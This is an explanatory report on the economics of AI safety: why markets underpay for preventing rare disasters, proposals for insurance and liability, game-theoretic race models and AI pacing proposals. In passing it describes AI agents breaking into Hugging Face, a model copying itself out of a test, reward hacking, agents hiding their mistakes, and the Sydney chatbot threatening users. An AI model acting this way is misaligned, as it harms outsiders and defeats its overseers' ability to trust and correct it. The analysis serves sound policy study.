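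Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions about AI on two axes: how seriously people take its potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. They say that many AI chief executives see the potential but ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI's progress to keep society safe. Others, they say, see the obstacles and use them to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years, so they would ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient.

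They therefore want defences that don't depend on aligning every model or keeping it out of the wrong hands, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Their plan includes alignment, but they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, its most neglected part. For instance, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer against both criminals and escaped AI agents.

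Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were nothing like a separate species. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, criticizes the language more sharply, arguing that talk of autonomous superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails policy. Metaphors can mislead people, but describing OpenAI's agents differently would not change the fact that they broke into Hugging Face.

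That attack also exposes a weakness in the argument about obstacles. Slow organisations delay the use of AI in hospitals and courts, but an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't have to wait for its victim to adopt AI. Recursive self-improvement would also happen inside a few companies that adopt new models faster than almost anyone.

Kapoor and colleagues' partial answer is that most tests of progress towards self-improvement use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that AI does much worse on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. OpenAI's statement that its agents do three days of work for each day of its researchers' work is compatible with this, because much of AI research consists of coding and experiments that are easy to check. But the rejected papers show only what those agents could do, and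 Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

Resilience would help most with the kind of failure seen so far, such as a break-in that someone eventually notices and repairs. It would help much less if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, because nobody would be left to recover. Kapoor and colleagues are right that a developer could align its own models and still leave the public exposed to other people's models, but they don't show that society could cope if developers failed at alignment.

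## Whether the market pays for work on unsolved safety problems

Much safety work earns money. A business will pay more for an AI agent that follows instructions, rarely makes mistakes and resists criminals who try to turn it against its users. But the same business has little reason to pay extra for a lower chance that a future model escapes its developer's control, since most of the people such a model might harm have no dealings with either company.

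Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts AI accidents by who gets hurt and how badly, with examples like these:

| | Harm to customers | Harm to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from a model | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare, with damage above $100 million | A coding agent adds a bug to a major technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model copies itself out of a test and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

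Competition gives developers a strong reason to protect their customers, who can leave, but much less reason to prevent rare disasters that hurt other people. A highly capable model that resisted correction could cause such a disaster.

### What a disaster would cost the company

An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's choice that falls on people outside the company. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using a model to make fake intimate images. The price of the model doesn't reflect the victim's suffering. They say companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace to its source.

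Courts can shift some of this cost back to the company by making it pay damages, but a company can't pay more than it has. Under limited liability, its shareholders can lose only what they invested.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI disaster would do $20 trillion of damage, and that a safeguard would cut its probability by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth 1% of $20 trillion to society, or $200 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, the disaster can cost its owners no more than that, so the same safeguard is worth only $10 billion to them. In general, for a reduction in probability $\Delta p$, damage $L$ and company value $V$,

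$$\text{value to society}=\Delta p\times L,\qquad \text{value to owners}=\Delta p\times\min(L,V).$$

If the safeguard cost $50 billion, society would get back four times the price, but the owners would be $40 billion worse off after buying it. Even owners who cared a great deal about safety could find the purchase hard to justify.

The size of the company in this example is realistic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) named Anthropic as one of three American companies that could go public in 2026 at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

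The $10 billion figure is right only if the disaster would certainly wipe out the company. The company might survive, because victims may struggle to prove who was responsible. Bengio and colleagues point out that harm from AI can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders and users all share responsibility. If the disaster had only a one-in-five chance of ruining the company, the safeguard would be worth $2 billion to the company's owners.

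Limited liability matters less for smaller disasters. Trout finds little evidence that the major developers lack the money to pay for accidents small enough to insure, at most about $20 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It could pay for a $20 billion accident seven times over, so a cap on its losses would not explain any neglect of that kind of risk.

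### Who invests too much and who too little

Even for ordinary accidents, a company may not get paid for all the safety it provides. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of a market where one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

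The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm can add safety training with its own data, and finally the firms compete for customers. Firm $i$'s cost for each unit it sells is

$$c_i=a+\frac{b}{(k_i+n^{\rho})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $a$ is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ sets the extra cost of accidents when training is imperfect. The firm adds $k_i$ units of safety training and the provider adds $n$. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training carries over to the firm's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly more training reduces accidents.

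Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so much of its gain is their loss. With five firms, moderately similar products ($\gamma=0.5$ on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and $\beta=1$, the formulas imply about 53% more safety training than would be most profitable for the industry as a whole. The extra training lowers the industry's profit but may benefit the public.

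The provider may invest too little. Its training makes the model safer for every firm, but it pays the whole cost and recovers only part of the benefit through fees. It has also already spent the money by the time it bargains, so it can't threaten to withhold the training. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each negotiates alone. In the case where firms still add training of their own and pay by subscription, the provider's investment is

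$$\phi^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

times the best level for the industry, where $\phi$ is its bargaining power. With $\phi$ and $\rho$ both equal to one half, it does a quarter of the training that it should.

Frontier developers are in the provider's position, which suggests that markets may underpay for safety work by the company best able to fix a shared model. But the provider's incentive to do this work grows with the number of firms it serves. If it serves enough firms, it may do so much safety training that they add none of their own, and the largest developers have many business customers.

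Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful. Neither assumption fits unsolved problems well. Nobody knows what data would make a superintelligence trustworthy, and some possible safeguards, such as limits on what an agent may do, would make it less valuable to customers. If a provider can underinvest in safety its customers want and it knows how to supply, it probably has even less reason to pay for research that may fail and would mostly protect other people.

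### Why competition neglects rare disasters

Trout gives several reasons to expect this neglect. One is that rivals can use a developer's safety research without paying for it. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $60 million in expected losses. Together they would gain a net $200 million, but any one of them would lose $40 million by funding it alone.

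Research is also a fixed cost that a developer pays in advance. It costs the same whether the developer has half the market or a tenth, so a developer that loses sales to competitors gets less back for each dollar of research. Developers racing for market share also have reason to favour whatever research wins customers soonest.

A serious accident would hurt every developer's reputation. Trout compares such an accident to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The whole industry therefore has a reason to prevent accidents, but a company that caused one would bear only part of the damage to the industry, so each company may do less to prevent accidents than all of them would want.

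Psychology makes the problem worse. Founders of young companies tend to be optimistic, and people generally pay too little attention to disasters they have never seen. Managers may also expect to change jobs within a few years. Cancelling a safety project saves money this year, while the accident it was meant to prevent may never happen, or may happen under their successor.

These arguments come mostly from economic theory. The evidence from other industries is limited and mixed. One study that Trout cites found that companies in more concentrated industries did more to control pollution, but a later study contradicted it. So competition doesn't always make companies take less care to avoid harming outsiders.

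### What insurance and liability would have to look like

Insurance can make a company pay now for the risk of a future disaster. If a developer had a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $100 million a year, even if no accident ever happened. An insurer could also inspect the company, refuse to cover reckless projects and pay for research that helps all its customers. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

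Developers' existing insurance policies probably cover most of the small accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot's false statements. They almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit how much the insurer pays for each mistake. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes, and doesn't expect insurers to fix this unless governments intervene.

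Trout proposes a law that would require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to want them to be careful. A developer could not meet the requirement through its own insurance company, because it would be paying itself.

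Liability would have to cover the same disasters. Trout favours holding the developer alone liable for a narrow set of catastrophes that harm outsiders, without requiring victims to prove carelessness. This would address the problem Bengio and colleagues describe, that nobody can show which company or decision was at fault. But Trout would also cap the developer's liability, so the public would still bear any damage above the cap unless there were some further charge.

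In Tsoy's model, if a regulator transfers part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody invests more in safety. New liability does increase investment, provided that more training can prevent most of the harm. Otherwise it may mainly make AI less profitable and leave less money for safety. Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard never lowers investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

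An insured company may take less care because it knows its insurer will pay, and insurers sometimes underprice policies to win business. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so a law requiring such insurance could benefit its industry, although the company did not fund the research.

The biggest obstacle is the size of the worst disasters. A $20 billion policy would cover a thousandth of the damage in the $20 trillion example. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, and no private insurer can cover human extinction. Trout therefore suggests that governments could charge developers premiums for these risks and spend the money on safety. In the $20 trillion example, the right premium would be $2 billion for every hundredth of a percentage point of risk.

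Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to set the right premium, and different experts' estimates would imply vastly different premiums. Governments have struggled to set premiums even for better-understood dangers. The American programmes for nuclear accidents and terrorism charge nearly flat rates, which give a careful company no discount. A rough charge that fell when a developer adopted specific safeguards would still reward some care, but whoever set it would have to know which safeguards work.

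### What developers chose to research

If commercial incentives matter, they should affect which safety problems companies study. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tested this for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. They searched company websites and a large online archive for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each paper in the one category that fitted it best. They found 80 papers:

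| Subject | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Understanding the inner workings of models | 19 |
| Making models reliable in unusual situations | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designing systems that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Building small examples of misaligned models to study | 1 |
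| Safety among interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues also asked how each kind of research might help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. The most popular kind of research does well on usefulness. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made models much more helpful.

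Research on power-seeking has less commercial appeal. A company that wants an agent to run a supply chain needs it to make long plans and pursue its goals persistently, and a safeguard against power-seeking might make it worse at both. The danger also comes mostly from future models, so fixing it does little for a developer's reputation today.

The commercial explanation fits the second most popular subject, research into models' inner workings, less well. Few customers notice this research, and it benefits products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of these papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the papers may reflect the company's history and values, or help it recruit researchers.

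A count of papers is a crude measure. One paper may take one person a week, while another takes a large team a year. Companies may also keep some work secret, especially research on defending models from attack, because publishing it could help attackers. The share of staff and computing power that a company gives each problem would be better evidence of its priorities.

The figures are also more than two years old, and developers have since moved into neglected areas. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, for example, is about overseeing models that may misbehave. Delaney and colleagues expected three subjects to stay neglected without outside funding: small examples of misaligned models, systems that are safe by design, and safety among interacting AI systems. The last became urgent in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. More research might not have prevented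 the attack, but companies had published little about this kind of failure before it occurred.

### The pressure on Anthropic's finances

Anthropic's documents for its planned share sale show how much a developer now depends on growth. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan reports. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it bought expensive computing power on short-term contracts. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

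Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, so it is a poor guide to the company's financial health. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and says it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

The larger source of pressure is Anthropic's spending commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months. If sales stayed at the third-quarter level, they would total about $68 billion over those 12 months, slightly less than these payments alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96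 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing power, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic has enough money to meet the next year's payments even if growth stops, so it could afford a delay for safety, though a long one would be much harder to afford. Another quarter of 47% growth would add $8 billion to quarterly revenue, and a delay that prevented this growth would cost the company that much revenue every quarter until it caught up. Investors and employees who own shares would notice the loss.

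Financial trouble can also change which risks a company worries about. In an economic model Trout describes, companies that mainly fear bankruptcy from poor sales take less care than companies that mainly fear bankruptcy from an accident. A developer with huge bills could move towards the first group if its growth stalled. It could use the computing power it has bought to run safety experiments, but someone has to pay for that computing power, and customers pay for products rather than safety experiments.

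Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 words for the risk section of the filing Meta published before it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

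Yet Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else, and wants a second kind of prospectus for AI. Prospectuses exist to protect investors, so this is as much a gap in the law as a failing of Anthropic's. The company is legally required to tell investors how a disaster could affect their shares, but not to use this document to tell the public how it could affect them.

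Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing. He reads the business plan as centered on recursive self-improvement, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals. A company selling shares has good reason to sound ordinary and ambitious, so the wording is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a crisis, though it suggests what Anthropic thinks investors want to hear.

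### Whether better-aligned models sell better

There is a good case that the market does more for alignment than all this implies. Customers are giving AI agents access to their code, money and private records. An agent that cheats on a task or deletes the wrong files is a bad product, regardless of any later risk to humanity. Delaney and colleagues note that Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when its Bing chatbot took on a persona called Sydney and threatened users. They expect reliability to become essential as companies sell AI for more serious work, such as surgery.

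In Tsoy's model, too, a provider can charge more for a safer system even if it bears no direct blame for accidents, because a safer system saves its customers money. Customers are therefore already willing to pay for progress on some unsolved problems. Reward hacking is the best example, since a business that asks for working software doesn't want an agent that only makes the tests pass.

Anthropic has made safety part of its public identity, and its revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, which fits this view. But Axios credited its lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Those customers may value the models' alignment, or they may find the models better at writing code. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to offer similar customers equally capable models that differed in alignment and see how much more they would pay for the more aligned one.

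Customers can also reward developers only for safety they can see. Trout cites research showing that companies tend to take too little care when buyers know little about a product's risks. Customers will quickly notice when an agent breaks a program, but may never notice when it hides its mistakes well. Training that only hid the bad behaviour could therefore raise sales as much as training that removed it.

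Independent testers could help by certifying qualities that customers can't judge, much as crash ratings do for car buyers. Customers would then have a reason to pay for an agent that is honest when nobody is checking. But car buyers pay most readily for the safety of the people inside the car. Similarly, even a well-informed customer would have little reason to pay much more for a model that is less likely to harm people who don't use it.

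## Whether one developer can slow down while its rivals do not

A developer that slows down for safety bears the disadvantages alone, while everyone shares the benefit, including its rivals. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps show when a company would slow down anyway.

Suppose two companies each choose every quarter whether to slow down ("pace") or not ("race"). The table gives one company's payoffs in made-up units, and its rival faces the same ones.

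| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company paces | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 1 |

If the two companies play only once, each does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by both slowing down.

Playing repeatedly can change this. Suppose each company paces until the other races, and then races forever. Let $\delta$ be the weight a company puts on the next quarter compared with this one. Pacing forever is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. A company that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later quarter, so it keeps pacing if

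$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 0.5. If cheating stays hidden for two quarters, the cheat collects 5 twice before the rival reacts. The condition becomes $\delta^2\ge 0.5$, so the weight must be at least about 0.71. If it stays hidden for a year, the weight must be at least 0.84.

The weight a company puts on the future depends on its patience and on how likely the race is to end soon. If it sees a 40% chance that whoever is ahead next quarter will win for good, it can't put a weight above 0.6 on what happens after that. Such a company would slow down if its rival could spot cheating immediately, but not if cheating stayed hidden for two quarters. Even a very patient company will race if it expects its rival to race regardless, so each company also needs some reason to trust that the other will slow down.

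### A race with only one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-shot race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

The result depends on three other quantities:

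- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $\mu$ is the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, so when $\mu$ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- $e$ is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At $e=0$ it doesn't care who succeeds, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster is

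$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

whenever $\mu$ is less than $en$, and zero otherwise. With $\mu=1$ and maximum enmity, two teams run a 50% risk and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely, because winning is no longer worth the extra danger. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

The model's most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and $\mu=2$, there is no risk if neither team knows any team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if both know both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while one that knows nothing must plan for an average race. But when enmity and $\mu$ are both low, sharing everything can be safer than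 each team knowing only its own capability. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win.

Secrecy has the opposite effect in the repeated game, where it hides cheating. Both results can be right, because in a race that happens only once, teams can use information about each other to judge how much they need to hurry, but they can't punish each other afterwards. AI companies release models every few months, which looks more like the repeated game, but the last stretch before superintelligence could be a one-time race.

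### A disaster that would ruin both companies

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the danger that makes pacing worthwhile, which the quarterly game leaves out. Two companies each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. While the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster can happen, which would end both companies' profits forever. The risk may grow with the distance above the threshold. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate $\beta$.

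Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as profitable as it is under the changing risk. What the companies do depends on where this hazard lies:

- **Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$:** they can't sustain pacing, because both earn more by racing.
- **Between that and $(1-g)\alpha$:** they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
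- **Above $(1-g)\alpha$:** pacing is stable, and racing no matter what is not.

When both companies slow down, each loses some growth but is harmed less by its rival's progress. A company that slows down alone loses growth without that benefit, which is why the two cutoffs differ. In one example in the middle range, a company with a small lead paces until its rival catches up, finds that the rival won't pace, and starts racing again. Its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the beginning. That small loss is enough for a company interested only in profit to choose racing.

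When two tied companies follow the pacing strategy, their behavior depends on how far safety has fallen behind. Below the threshold, they race up to it because there is no risk yet. At the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety does. Somewhat above it, they both pause until safety catches up. Too far above it, they both race. Their existing models stay dangerous during a pause, so in a long wait they would give up growth and still be exposed to disaster for much of the time.

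By the time the danger is obvious, safety may be so far behind that pausing is no longer in a company's interest. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and when companies are more patient. But if risk grows steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider models that a company uses internally before releasing them. If rivals see a new capability only when the company deploys it, the company can secretly build a lead that it keeps after they react. When the hazard is in the middle range and never rises above the upper cutoff, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay before rivals see the capability is short enough. Outside evaluators who can see internal models could shorten that delay.

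Unlike real companies, the companies in this model agree on how large the risk is. If one executive puts the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 25%, the first may race while the second would prefer to pace. The only cost of a disaster in the model is lost profits. The public would lose more than that, so it would want companies to pace at a much lower risk.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

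Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure companies' separate reasons to hurry. The paper models three labs in a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If they survive, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are tied.

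Going slower gives safety research more time, but it also keeps each generation of dangerous models in use for longer. In Gan's main example the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the risk. How much must another month of delay reduce it before a lab will wait? Gan measures the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. A single rule for all three labs would accept another month in return for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. That is the ordinary cost of getting paid a month later. A lab in a race demands 8.3 points:

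- 0.25 for getting paid later.
- 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, the rest being an externality that falls on its rivals.
- 7.5 because waiting lowers its chance of winning the prize.

The labs' choices differ greatly under different rules:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
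| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

How much of the risk comes from rivalry over the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the rivalry first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, so it looks like nearly the whole problem. But if each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33% while the labs are still competing for the prize. Averaged over both orders, the rivalry explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. That share drops to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

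These percentages rest on assumptions rather than measurements of real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. Gan then attributes to the prize whatever hurry the other two motives can't explain. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, that 50% share isn't a stable choice, however highly speed is valued. The model also leaves out the labs' revenue during the takeoff and the public benefits of getting better AI sooner, which helps to explain why the common rule comes so close to a halt.

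Gan also tests what happens if only one lab slows down. If it cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would require, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. That 18-point fall would still be very large, but most of it follows from the assumption that each lab accounts for a third of the danger. Under that assumption, the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals didn't react at all.

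In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger comes only from the most capable company. If two companies are equally capable and one stops, the other still sets the frontier and the risk stays the same. Slowing down alone therefore helps more against accidents that any lab could cause than against dangers that appear once any developer reaches a certain capability level.

In Gan's model, the race becomes more dangerous as labs are added. Two labs use 11% of their computing power for research and run a 53% risk, while four use as much as they can and run an 81% risk. Surprisingly, labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead and each would face the full danger of advancing the shared frontier. But real companies keep some research private and delay publishing the rest, and foreign rivals can read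 what they publish.

### What people do in a laboratory race

All these models assume that companies calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports how people played an AI race game. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, 44% of whom were South African.

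Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The winner got a prize worth £2, far more than the payments for each round. But winners who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, a risk losers did not face. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

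Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter. Neither prediction held. Participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict who would choose it. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a small to moderate difference.

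The odds that someone would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the result held in every version they ran.

There is good evidence that people copied a rival's risk-taking, but only a hint of the result in the paper's title, that falling behind made them reckless. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant ($p=0.048$), and was no longer significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

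Results from an experiment with a £2 prize may not carry over to AI companies. Executives can take months over a decision, consult lawyers and read what their rivals publish. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, whereas the disasters that worry AI developers would hurt everyone. The experiment does make one part of the theory more believable. People with no special taste for risk responded to unsafe play by playing unsafely themselves, so one company's shortcut could spread through the industry even if every executive were cautious.

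### Agreements between competitors

Companies could agree on a pace, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals, especially those that fix prices or limit output. Gan notes that the US Justice Department treats qualifying research joint ventures and standard-setting more leniently, under a "rule of reason" that weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan's model supports treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but it doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

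A pacing agreement could be a safety standard, but it would also be an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly, which is what the subscribers who sued over Amodei's September proposals complain about. According to Gan, a common rule would free computing power to serve customers with existing models but make them wait longer for better ones. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose overall.

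Companies could try to avoid making an illegal agreement by each announcing its own limits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model this can be enough to slow development, because companies that watch each other can keep to a slower pace without a contract. It may not protect them legally, since the subscribers argue that public support for someone else's proposal was itself an illegal agreement. A law that set the pace would be safer for the companies, because they would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

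Even with an exemption from antitrust law, companies that agreed to slow down could cheat. If they all slowed down equally, their relative positions would not change, so a company that secretly sped up could still take the lead. The agreement would need a way to detect cheating.

### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Amodei proposed that the United States write pacing into law. The law would have five parts:

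- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and records
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The first three parts would mainly help outsiders see what a company is doing. Only the last two would directly limit its speed, and Gan's results suggest that those two matter most. Gan examines the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It requires safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties. In Gan's model, raising every lab's spending on safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the risk of a race from 75% to about 54%. The reduction would be larger if the labs did not respond by racing faster. The same spending under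 a common speed rule would cut the risk to about 4%.

But a speed limit that nobody can check would reward the company most willing to break it. The evaluators and audits are therefore useful for enforcing the limits, even if they would do little to slow a race by themselves. Audits could also change a company's mind about how dangerous its own AI is, an effect that Gan's model leaves out.

Congress had largely stalled on AI, but the law's prospects improved when Democrats won both houses in the November elections. They take control in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the party's leaders support a bill on AI's risks and could pass one over the next few years, though President Trump may resist it. A few years is a long time compared with the 18-month takeoff in Gan's example.

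### Limits tied to perplexity

Any speed limit needs a speedometer. Eight days before Amodei's essay, Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability $p_i$ to each token that actually comes next. Over $N$ tokens, its loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

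and its perplexity is $e$ raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Lower is better.

Pachocki argues that the varied methods used in AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity directly measures progress in that process. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his plan, under which labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI.

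OpenAI's figures show why the spacing of these limits would matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the 13 models for which OpenAI published results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the limits were 0.1 apart, a lab would have taken four and a half years to get from one to the next at the old rate, but would take less than eight months at the new rate.

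Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss measures only pre-training and misses what a model learns from later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on capability, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

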